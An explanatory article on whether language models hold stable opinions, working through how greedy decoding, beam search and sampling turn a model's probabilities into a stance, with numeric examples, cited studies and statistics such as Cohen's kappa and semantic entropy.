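# Whether language models have stable opinions, and why the same opinion recurs under different decoding methods

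## What it means to ask whether a language model has stable opinions

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies turn these models into chat assistants like ChatGPT, which often take a side when people ask for their views on politics, morals and public figures. A *stated opinion* is a sentence in a model's output that takes a position on a question without an agreed answer. Its *stance* is that position, which can be for, against or neutral. Neither term implies that the model believes anything. Researchers have tried for several years to measure whether stated opinions are stable, and their results depend heavily on what they keep fixed and what they vary.

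In December 2022, a writer at the Harvard Library Innovation Lab asked ChatGPT how it felt about the estate tax. It replied that it had no personal opinion. The writer then asked for a poem about the estate tax and got five stanzas that ended firmly in favour of it. Other poems opposed methamphetamine and supported marijuana. When the writer regenerated the poems, those about athlete's foot were negative every time, while those about J. Edgar Hoover, the long-time director of the FBI, switched between favourable and unfavourable. The writer's answer to whether these were stable opinions or random picks was "some of both". The post is an anecdote and the writer published no tally, but the contrast between the two subjects is what we would expect from the way a model produces text.

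### How a stance comes out of a language model

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe it as a conditional probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens so far. A separate routine picks the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The *prompt* is the text in place when this loop begins. In a chat product, it may include hidden instructions that the operator put before the user's text. The Harvard writer counted those instructions among the sources of ChatGPT's opinions, along with the training data, the human graders and the output filters.

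A *decoding method* is the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, beam search keeps the few most probable partial texts and returns the most probable complete one, and sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Sampling usually uses a *temperature* τ, which raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one.

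Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer on whether voting should be compulsory, and the model assigns a probability of 60 percent to "Yes" and 40 percent to "No". At temperature 1, each answer appears with those probabilities. The chance of "Yes" rises to 69 percent at temperature 0.5 and 88 percent at 0.2. As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding and "Yes" comes out every time, even though the model's underlying probabilities are still 60 and 40 percent. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports the same effect in survey work, where low temperatures made the answers to several questions collapse onto a single option.

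Most answers run longer than one word, and many different texts amount to the same answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) adds them up like this:

P(a | x) = Σ π(y | x), over every text y for which A(y) = a

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete text, π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly that text (the product of its token probabilities), and A(y) is the answer that a reader takes from it. An answer's probability is the total probability of all texts that give that answer. The *answer distribution* consists of these probabilities for every possible answer to one exact prompt, and the *stance probability* is their total for all answers on the same side. There are too many possible texts to check each one, so researchers estimate both by sampling many answers and counting.

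In these terms, a hostile poem about athlete's foot has a stance probability near 1, and a hostile poem about Hoover has one near 0.5. The Harvard writer pictured a landscape with a broad valley for "athlete's foot is bad" and a much narrower one for the opposite view. Hoover sat on a ridgeline, from which the first random lines could lead down either side. A few regenerations can't reliably distinguish the two cases, because three poems in a row will all take the same stance a quarter of the time even if the stance probability is exactly one half.

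A language model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, learned in training, and each of its answers is one sequence of words that a decoding method picked using the model's probabilities. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers the player's questions and finally names the object. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

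Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a stricter version with a secret number. The experimenter keeps the temperature at zero until the closing question, so every run has the same text and internal state up to that point, and then samples randomly. Any difference between the revealed numbers therefore comes from the random sampling at the end. The same reasoning applies to the two kinds of Hoover poem. If the weights and the full prompt were the same, the opposite verdicts came from random sampling, and neither is more ChatGPT's view of Hoover than the other.

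The answer also depends on whether one asks a base model or a post-trained model. A *base model* has been trained only to predict text, and a *post-trained model* is the same network after further training to act as an assistant, often on human ratings of its answers. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B an 18-item psychological questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base model scored within the human range for good, safe and alive. The post-trained version scored significantly lower on all three, and the two did not differ on enticing. This is only one pair of models, so post-training may not generally produce a gloomier outlook, but it shows that what Llama thinks of the world can depend on which version is asked.

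### Why a fluent answer is no evidence of a settled view

When a language model gives four well-ordered reasons for compulsory voting, we can't infer that it favors the policy, because the same model will give four reasons against it on request. People tend to take confidence as a sign of conviction, and a person who can give such reasons has probably thought about the issue and decided in favor.

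Experiments on persuasion show that a language model can be about equally persuasive on either side of a question. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. In the study using the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 814 participants, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as better, although fact-checking gave the claims in them an average accuracy of 67.5 out of 100, compared with 87.0 for the claims against. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to argue for the theories. Some models therefore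 won't argue both sides of everything, but the evidence for this is their refusal, and GPT-4o's prose showed no sign of reluctance on either side.

Language models can also argue persuasively for an assigned side on opinion questions, which, unlike most questions about conspiracy theories, have no right answer. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned debating sides on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. GPT-4 did about as well as human opponents, or better when it had personal details about the other person. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe an experiment in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election and moved support by around two or three points towards the candidate they were told to favour.

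The internal consistency of a long answer is also weak evidence of a stable opinion. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including any stance already stated. Once an answer on compulsory voting has opened with "Yes", the model is much more likely to continue with reasons for "Yes" than with reasons for "No". Ten supporting sentences are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence, since they may all follow from one early token that could have been "No".

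Asking the model to explain its answer does not solve this problem, because the explanation is more text, generated with the answer already in context. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to match written answers to their authors' ages, then were told the correct ages and asked to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 used self-diagnostic words such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. In independent sessions with blind presentation, it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment.

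A model may still settle on an answer before writing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe of the network's internal activity could often identify the final answer before the model had written any of its reasoning. When the researchers pushed that activity towards a wrong answer, the model changed its answer and sometimes made up premises to support it. The questions had correct answers, so the result may not carry over to opinions. But here too the evidence of commitment came from inside the network, while the written reasons supported whichever answer the model held.

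### Six things "stable" can mean

"You can't really declare that a large language model is biased," Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, said in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), if its answers change when someone rephrases or translates the question. To say that a person has a bias is to expect similar behaviour in a variety of circumstances, and he thought that nobody had established as much for language models. The circumstances can vary in at least six ways. Suppose a model has once answered yes to "Should voting be compulsory?" Its opinion could be stable in any of these senses:

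- On repeated runs, the model supports compulsory voting nearly every time someone sends it that exact prompt.
- Under another decoding method, the answer is still yes when beam search replaces greedy decoding.
- Under another wording, the model takes the same side when the question reads "Should the law require every citizen to vote?"
- On related questions, its answers fit the first one, so that it accepts some penalty for citizens who stay at home without a good reason.
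- In its choices, it picks the draft that makes voting compulsory when a user has it select one of two election laws.
- After counter-argument, it still supports compulsory voting when the user has objected that a right to vote includes a right to abstain.

Stability across repeated runs is the easiest kind to test, since anyone can send a prompt again. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, can repeat a prompt up to twenty times automatically. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran a survey of 42 questions about human nature, knowledge and the world ten times on each of eight models. The differences between models persisted across runs, though less reliably than on the 18-item questionnaire, where each model's scores varied little from run to run.

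How consistent a model is also depends on the subject. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared ten long answers per question, sampled at temperature 0.9, and found that the values behind them were more consistent on everyday moral dilemmas than on social and political questions. Moore's team likewise found models less consistent on euthanasia than on Thanksgiving.

Swapping the decoding method can look like a harsher test than it is. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared temperature 0 with the vendor's recommended setting for eleven models and found no significant difference in the scores of any of them. Taken alone, that is reassuring. But Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, give a reason for caution. They split the variation in a model's score on a political questionnaire into two parts:

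Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

C is the score and s is one version of the prompt. The first term is the spread of answers to a fixed prompt, averaged over all versions, and the second is how much the average answer varies between versions. Lowering the temperature shrinks the first term. In the four largest of the eight open-weight models, however, the total stayed roughly the same, because the models' choices became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt as they became sharper. A model using greedy decoding can therefore give the same answer every time to one prompt but reverse it when someone changes a few words.

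*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that, according to Microsoft's documentation, reasoning models on Azure do not support the temperature setting. Users of these models can repeat a prompt but cannot turn off the randomness.

Researchers also define "consistent" differently. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore et al., 2024) measures agreement across paraphrases, related questions, answer formats and languages, a list it describes as not exhaustive. The list does not cover whether models' choices match what they state. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier comparisons that found substantial gaps between the two. The list also omits responses to counter-arguments, which *MillStone* (2025) tests by putting arguments for one side or both into the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. A change is not necessarily a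 fault, since people are also expected to respond to good objections.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) found that the OpenAssistant model was the most stable when measured by how much average scores changed between text formats, but a version of GPT-3.5 was the most stable when measured by whether rank order stayed the same. The paper also warns that a model may show little change simply because it fails at the task, a caution that applies to every test of this kind.

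### Why two decoding methods might agree

Anyone can put the compulsory-voting question to an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, under greedy decoding and again under beam search, and may well get the same stance both times. One explanation is a stable *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of circumstances, including untried ones. If the model has such a tendency in favour of compulsory voting, its support should also appear under new wordings and in its choices. The match could also be a coincidence. Two unrelated procedures that each favoured either side equally often would agree on half of all two-sided questions by chance, so one match is weak evidence of a disposition.

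A more mundane possibility is that greedy decoding and beam search agree because they use the same probabilities. Both run on the same weights and prompt, and both search for highly probable text, so they could easily return the same stance even if the model leaned only slightly toward it. A disposition may be the cause of that lean, but the shared probabilities would produce the agreement even without one.

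## How greedy and beam decoding arrive at the same opinion

Greedy decoding and beam search often produce the same opinion because they use the same probabilities. They can also produce opposite opinions, mostly because the model has more ways of wording one side than the other.

### The two algorithms

At step t, greedy decoding picks

yₜ = argmax π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), over every token v in the vocabulary

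Here x is the prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens written so far, and π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability that v comes next. "Argmax" means the token with the highest probability. Greedy decoding stops when the most likely next token is the marker that ends the answer, and it never changes an earlier token.

Beam search ranks its unfinished texts by the probability of the whole text so far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual score:

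score(y₁ … yₜ) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This sum ranks texts in the same order as the product of their token probabilities. It is also easier for a computer to handle, because the product for a long text is a tiny number. The *beam width*, B, is the number of texts that the search keeps. It works like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and keep the B most probable first tokens.
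2. Run the model on each of these partial texts and extend each one with every token in the vocabulary. With a width of 4 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this makes 200,000 candidates.
3. Keep the B candidates with the highest scores and drop the rest, even if every continuation of an earlier text goes with them.
4. Set aside any text that has reached its end marker, and repeat from step 2 with the others.
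5. When no unfinished texts remain, or the length limit is reached, return the finished text with the highest score.

Greedy decoding is beam search with a width of 1. At that width, beam search keeps only one text each round. All extensions of that text share the same beginning, so the extension with the highest total score is the one with the most likely next token.

*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) shows how a larger beam width can change the start of an output as more tokens are generated. Its example continues the text "Students opened their doors" one token at a time. Greedy decoding added a word to the previous output at each step, up to "to the public on Friday". Beam search also produced "to the public" at first, but replaced it with "for the first time" one token later and with "at 6 p.m" one token after that. It could replace an opening "Yes" in the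 same way if an answer that began with "No" scored higher by the end.

Greedy and beam decoding are both classed as deterministic in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), meaning that neither involves chance, although rounding differences between computers can occasionally change the choice between two almost equally probable options. Both methods aim at probable text, but neither is guaranteed to find the *mode*, the single most probable complete answer. According to *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, beam search consistently finds more probable texts than greedy decoding does but can still miss the mode.

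Neither greedy nor beam decoding uses the stance probability. Each method follows individual texts, and the user sees the stance of the text it selects.

### When they agree and when they split

Suppose a model's answer to "Should voting be compulsory?" always opens with "Yes" or "No", with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Several wordings can follow each opening word, and the most likely one has a probability of 0.6 in both cases. The most likely Yes answer then has a probability of 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, and the most likely No answer has a probability of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. Greedy decoding picks "Yes" as its first token, so it returns a Yes answer. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both opening words, but it also returns a Yes answer because 0.33 is greater than 0.27. The two methods agree, although 45 percent of sampled answers from this model would oppose compulsory voting.

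The two methods can return different opinions if Yes and No keep their probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 but the wordings change. Suppose 90 percent of No's probability goes to one stock sentence about people being free to stay at home, while Yes's probability is split among several reasons, the likeliest of which has only 40 percent. The likeliest Yes text then has a probability of 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, and the likeliest No text has 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. Greedy decoding still returns Yes because "Yes" is the likelier first token, but beam search returns No because it finds the No text, which is almost twice as probable. This illustrates Aboulalaâ's point that taking the likeliest token at every step does not, in general, produce the likeliest sequence. The model's lean towards compulsory voting is unchanged, and a majority of samples would still support it.

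Greedy and beam decoding can also agree on a stance that differs from that of most sampled answers. Suppose the model has only three possible one-word answers, "No" with a probability of 0.40, "Yes" with 0.35 and "Definitely" with 0.25. Greedy decoding returns "No" because it is the most probable first token, and beam decoding returns it because it is the most probable complete answer, even though 60 percent of sampled answers would be in favour.

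Holtzman, West and colleagues studied this problem in multiple-choice tests in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). Different strings for the same idea, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability, so the correct idea can score lower than a less likely one that has only one common name. They corrected for this by adjusting each option's score for how likely that option was in the general context of the task. The correction consistently improved results for GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on various datasets, so the problem affected real results, at least for those older models.

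According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), such competition can't change which listed answer wins if the combined probability of all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. In the voting example, comparing only "Yes" and "No" puts "No" ahead by 0.05. "Definitely" has a probability of 0.25, far more than that gap, and counting it as "Yes" would put "Yes" ahead.

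### A rule for the beam's choice

These results follow from one inequality. Let p be the stance probability of Yes. Let a be the share of p that belongs to the likeliest Yes text, and b the corresponding share for No. The best Yes text then has a probability of pa, and the best No text has (1 − p)b. If beam search finds the most probable text, it returns Yes when

pa > (1 − p)b

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)a gives p/(1 − p) > b/a. The left side is the odds of Yes, which are 1.22 when p is 0.55. Greedy decoding returns Yes when the odds exceed 1, if each stance has a single opening word. The two methods therefore disagree when the odds lie between 1 and b/a. If the likeliest wording has the same share for Yes and No, b/a is 1 and the methods always agree.

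Solving for p, beam search returns Yes when p > b/(a + b). A researcher may have an estimate of p and a but no idea of b. Since b can't exceed 1, Yes is certain if pa > 1 − p, which means

p > 1/(1 + a)

The table applies both thresholds to the three examples.

| Example | p | a | b | Beam returns Yes above p = | Certain for any b above p = | Greedy | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes |
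| Stock sentence for No | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.71 | Yes | No |
| "Yes" and "Definitely" | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 | No | No |

None of these examples has a p high enough for certainty. When the shares are equal, beam search returns Yes only because No's probability is also spread over different wordings.

The comparison with greedy decoding assumes that the stance word comes first, but many answers start with something neutral. Suppose the model opens with "This is a difficult question" 60 percent of the time and then supports compulsory voting in 40 percent of cases. Otherwise it opens with "Democracies depend on turnout" and then supports it in 95 percent of cases. In total, 62 percent of samples are in favour (0.24 + 0.38). Greedy decoding picks the "difficult question" opening, because it is more likely, and then opposes compulsory voting, unlike the majority of samples.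 If we ignore any further variation in wording, a beam search of width 2 compares 0.36 for the most probable answer against with 0.38 for the most probable answer in favour, and returns the latter, in line with the majority.

### Why long answers break the guarantee

For answers of ordinary length, the guarantee is almost useless because a is tiny. Even if the likeliest Yes text is very predictable, with each of the 50 tokens after "Yes" having a probability of 0.9, a is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Yes is then guaranteed only if p exceeds 99.5 percent.

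Most text is less predictable than that. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, had two older models complete unfinished sentences 100 times each. On average, at least 98 percent of the completions in each set were distinct, even though none ran past the end of a sentence, so no single wording can have been very probable. The most probable wording would be more likely in a model that concentrates its probability on a few texts.

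Without the guarantee, the outcome depends on the ratio b/a, which can grow large as small differences in predictability compound over many tokens. Suppose each token of the likeliest No text has a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the likeliest Yes text of the same length. The ratio is then about 3 after 50 tokens, 9 after 100 and 81 after 200. A search that actually found the mode would return No unless p exceeded 75, 90 or 99 percent respectively. At 200 tokens, it would return the stance with the more predictable prose almost regardless of which stance the model favors.

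A beam of ordinary width may never compare these endings. Suppose a model again opens with "Yes" at 0.55 and "No" at 0.45, and two equally likely words can follow each. The two Yes texts then have a probability of 0.275 each and the two No texts 0.225 each, so a beam of width 2 drops both No texts. If each remaining text then branches into ten equally likely endings, the search returns a Yes text with a probability of 0.0275. If one of the dropped No texts had only one possible continuation, its probability would have stayed at 0.225, about eight times as high.

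In *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?*, Meister, Cotterell and Vieira (2020) describe the rate at which beam search misses the mode as "overwhelmingly high". These misses probably make greedy decoding and beam search agree on opinions more often than the inequality implies. A narrow beam can drop one of the two stances within a few tokens, and the surviving opening will often be the one greedy decoding would have picked.

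The score itself may also change the result. Every additional token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, so the plain score favours short answers. Many programs therefore apply *length normalisation*, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as

normalised score(y) = score(y) / |y|^α

where |y| is the number of tokens and α is usually between 0.6 and 1. Suppose the best No text is two tokens long, the word and a full stop, and has a probability of 0.27. The best Yes text adds a reason, is eight tokens long and has a probability of 0.10. Their plain scores are −1.31 and −2.30, so No wins. With α = 1 the normalised scores are −0.65 and −0.29, and Yes wins. It also wins with α = 0.6, at −0.66 against −0.86.

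Length normalisation does not change the ranking of two texts of equal length, since it divides both scores by the same number. It can matter a great deal when the model tends to give reasons for one side of a question but not the other, because the texts then differ in length. Greedy decoding does not use length normalisation, so an apparent disagreement between the two methods may come from the value the programmer chose for the normalisation setting, α.

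### Empty answers and the move to sampling

The most probable answer to a question about compulsory voting may contain no opinion. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used an exact search, which always finds the most probable response, on 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, that response was empty in 70.7 percent of cases. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16 and 7.7 percent. Some of the non-empty responses were no better. Guanaco's were often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated it.

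LLaMA's non-empty modes mostly came from prompts that asked for a single fact. In Alpaca and Guanaco, the empty modes generally came from questions with no single clear answer. Opinion questions are closer to this second group, though the study did not test them separately.

Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfectly trained model could have the same problem, because an open question can have so many good answers that each gets very little probability. For example, a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, while a small fraction of the training examples are one of ten useless texts. If a model learns these proportions exactly, one of the useless texts becomes the most probable output as soon as their combined share exceeds about 8 in 10³⁰. With only 20 good answers, as for the translation of a simple sentence, that share would have to exceed a third.

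In the voting example, when p is 0.55 and a is 0.005, the most probable Yes text has a probability of 0.00275. If the model gives an empty answer three times in a thousand, that answer is more probable than any Yes text. Sampling would rarely produce it, but a search for the mode could return it every time. Length normalisation helps against answers that are too short, but Yoshida and colleagues point out that it doesn't help against useless text of normal length, such as a copy of the input.

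A wider beam can give worse answers because it gets closer to the mode. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2 continue a story about a herd of unicorns. With a width of 32, the larger model they used kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With a width of 64 or more, it stopped without writing anything, as did a still larger version. They also found each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, which explains how a search for probable text produces such loops. Their alternative, *nucleus sampling*, draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. This avoids the loops and the very unlikely tokens that make plain sampling incoherent.

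Aboulalaâ describes beam search as largely abandoned in conversational systems as of 2026, and nucleus sampling as the default in those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Wang and colleagues write that beam search works well when the length of the output is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation, and less well in dialogue, where length varies a lot. Greedy decoding has remained in wider use, and they note that standard model interfaces commonly offer it. Beam search still has specialised uses. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025), for example, uses it to improve estimates of how uncertain a model is. But anyone who wants to compare a chatbot's opinions under greedy and beam decoding will usually need an open-weight model, and ordinary users of chat products will seldom see the beam-search answer.

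### What experiments have found

Aina and Linzen's study includes a comparison similar to the arithmetic above, but with grammar in place of opinions. They used sentence openings such as "The employees understood the contract", which a writer can continue in two ways. The contract may be what the employees understood, or it may begin a new clause, as in "the contract would be changed very soon". Each reading allows many wordings, as a stance does.

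Under plain sampling, GPT-2 chose the new-clause reading 27 percent of the time on average, and an LSTM, an older type of network, chose it 19 percent of the time. Under beam search with a width of 16, the figures were 25 and 10 percent. Both models therefore favoured the other reading under both methods, and the LSTM favoured it more strongly under beam search. The beam figures are coarse because beam search gives one completion per prompt and there were 20 prompts, so 25 percent is five prompts and 10 percent is two. GPT-2's two-point difference between the methods is too small to mean much.

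Lowering the temperature or narrowing the nucleus also shifted GPT-2's completions towards the preferred reading, to between 22 and 24 percent. A method that concentrates on probable tokens tends to exaggerate the model's existing lean.

Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma (2024), in *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs*, had two versions of Llama 3 8B write the next turn in text-message chats and in negotiations over items for sale, using different beam widths. They measured how closely the result resembled what the human had written, in politeness, empathy, length and three other respects. Compared with greedy decoding, the resemblance was on average 3.8 percent better with two beams, 1.4 percent better with four, 2.3 percent worse with six and 0.2 percent better with eight. These differences are small and follow no steady trend. They also concern manner and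 content in general, so a model could become more polite without changing its opinions.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test on opinions in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. That test has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and the answers produce a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. The researchers gave it to four small open-weight models with ten prompts, and tried two values each for the number of beams, the temperature and top-k, a setting that limits sampling to the k most likely tokens.

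Temperature and top-k had no significant effect on either score in any of the models. The number of beams had no significant effect in Gemma or Mistral, but it strongly affected both scores in Falcon. Kamal and colleagues discuss only the Falcon result, although their table also shows a clear effect on Llama 3's social score (p = 0.00014).

Their table for a second questionnaire, 8 Values, shows effects of the number of beams, although they write that no decoding setting mattered there. For Falcon, the effect is significant on all four scales (p < 10⁻⁸). Mistral and Llama 3 each show a weaker effect on one scale, and Llama 3's (p = 0.03) could easily be chance among so many tests. Only Gemma shows no sign of an effect on either questionnaire. Their overall conclusion that decoding settings matter little is therefore fair for temperature and top-k, but too strong for beam search.

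The implications for greedy decoding are less clear, because Kamal and colleagues describe the experiment as using two values per setting but don't name them there, so one of the beam widths may or may not have been 1 (greedy decoding). For Falcon and Mistral, the average 8 Values scores were the same at both temperatures, which suggests that sampling was off in those runs and that the comparison was between two deterministic searches. The p-values also don't measure how far the scores moved.

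A total score can hide how individual answers changed. It may stay the same when a model's answers to two statements reverse and the effects cancel out, or it may move because "agree" became "strongly agree" throughout, without any answer changing sides. No published experiment seems to have compared a model's stance on each question under greedy decoding and beam search.

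## Whether agreement between decoding methods shows a stable disposition or chance

When greedy decoding and beam search both produce answers in favour of compulsory voting, the agreement may reflect a stable disposition or chance, which here can mean either coincidence or arbitrariness. The way the decoders work already rules out coincidence, but their agreement is very weak evidence against arbitrariness.

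### Coincidence and arbitrariness

A *coincidence* is a match between independent random draws, such as two coin tosses that both land heads. Greedy decoding and beam search both choose text without randomness, using the same model's probabilities, so their agreement is more like two people getting the same reading from one thermometer.

A stance is *arbitrary* if its lead is so small that a slight change would have reversed it. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 and "No" a probability of 0.49. Both decoding methods return "Yes", as they would if its probability were 0.99, but a slightly different prompt could make both return "No".

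Debevc and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 2 and found that the trade-off between randomness and sensitivity to the prompt was strongest in Qwen models. At temperature 1, changing the prompt moved these models' economic scores more than their social scores. Under deterministic decoding, the social scores became so sensitive to the prompt that they moved more than the economic scores.

The side taken in a long answer can also be arbitrary even when two decoding methods agree on it, because they may agree for unrelated reasons. Beam search may pick that side because its wording is predictable, while greedy decoding picks it because the most likely opening word leads to it.

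### What a single match is worth

Suppose a model's stance on compulsory voting is either firm or a near-tie, and both are equally likely before any test. If the stance is firm, assume that greedy and beam decoding always agree. If it is a near-tie, assume that they agree 80 percent of the time, since they share the same probabilities. The 80 percent is an assumption, as nobody seems to have measured it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the stance is firm, given a match, is

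(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

The match between decoding methods raises the probability of a stable disposition from 50 to 56 percent. The probability would rise to 67 percent if near-ties produced agreement half the time, as two coin flips would, and to 51 percent if they produced it 95 percent of the time.

A mismatch between decoding methods is stronger evidence than a match. Even a firm stance sometimes gives different results in long answers. If firm stances and near-ties are equally common, and the methods disagree on 5 percent of firm stances and 20 percent of near-ties, then a mismatch makes a near-tie 80 percent likely (0.20 / 0.25), while a match makes a firm stance only 54 percent likely (0.95 / 1.75).

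Running both methods again adds no evidence, because they will return the same two texts. Trying beam widths of 4, 8 and 16 adds a little, but these searches all use the same probabilities as before, so three more matches would not be independent evidence.

Sampling is far more informative. Suppose that 19 of 20 sampled answers support compulsory voting. The chance of exactly this result depends on the stance probability:

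- At 0.95, it is 20 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.377.
- At 0.5, it is 20 × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000019.

The result is about 20,000 times more likely at 0.95 than at 0.5. If the two values were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the model is evenly split is now roughly 1 in 20,000. Twenty samples show less reliably how firm a stance is, because the same result is only 6.5 times more likely at 0.95 than at 0.8, and 1.4 times more likely than at 0.9.

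The samples need to come from the model's own probabilities, at temperature 1 and without a nucleus cut-off. At temperature 0.2, a model that has only a 60 percent chance of giving a particular one-word answer at temperature 1 would give that answer at least 19 times out of 20 in nearly a third of such tests.

Even a perfect estimate would apply to only one prompt. Another prompt, such as "Should the law require every citizen to vote?", has its own answer distribution, and none of the twenty samples came from it.

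### Correcting for chance over many questions

Even over 200 questions, two decoders can agree on most answers by chance if one kind of answer is very common. Suppose two independent decoders each hedge on 80 percent of questions and take a side on the rest. Both will hedge on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of questions and both will take a side on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so they will agree on 68 percent. If two answers that take a side count as agreement only when they take the same side, and each decoder is for as often as against, the figure is 66 percent.

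*Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if two decoders answered independently but gave each kind of answer as often as the real ones do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If pₑ is 68 percent, an observed agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of 0.69, while 70 percent gives only 0.06.

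Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance agreement to more than two sets of answers. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used it to measure how consistent eight models' judgments about persuasive replies were across three runs with different random seeds. Seven models scored between 0.74 and 0.90. For the eighth, MiniMax-M2.5, any two runs gave the same judgment in at least 71 percent of cases, but its kappa was only 0.44 because chance alone would have produced agreement in roughly half of the cases.

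When greedy and beam decoding are compared, kappa removes the agreement that comes from an answer being common overall, such as a hedge. It does not remove the agreement that comes from both methods using the same probabilities on each question. If every question were a near-tie, with "Yes" slightly ahead on half of them and "No" on the other half, the two methods could still reach a kappa close to 1. A high kappa would confirm that the two methods share a source, which is already known, but would not show whether any of the stances were firm.

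### Measuring spread by meaning

Sampling needs its own summary measure because twenty sampled answers will often have twenty different wordings. *Entropy* measures how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes, and is zero when one outcome is certain. If each wording counted as a separate outcome, the entropy would be ln 20, or about 3.0, and the model would seem to have no settled answer.

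*Semantic entropy*, which *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* credits to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), first groups the samples by meaning and then measures the spread over the groups:

H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), over every group c

P(c) is the share of samples in group c. For 19 answers in favour and one against, the entropy H is 0.20, while for ten of each it is 0.69, the maximum for two groups. For opinions, it makes sense to group answers by stance rather than by meaning, since two answers can support compulsory voting for different reasons.

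Beam search can help with this kind of measurement if one keeps all the finished texts instead of only the best. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (December 2025) addresses the problem that random samples of short answers are often identical. With ten samples per question from a small Gemma model, 30 to 50 percent of the shorter outputs were repeats. The paper instead takes the ten texts that beam search returns, which are all different, and weights each by its probability. It proves that this gives a smaller expected error than ten random samples whenever the ten texts hold more than 84.2 percent of the total probability, which was true for 22.7 percent of 2,000 trivia questions. The error can also be smaller below that threshold, and the paper reports better uncertainty estimates from beam search than from sampling across six question-answering datasets.

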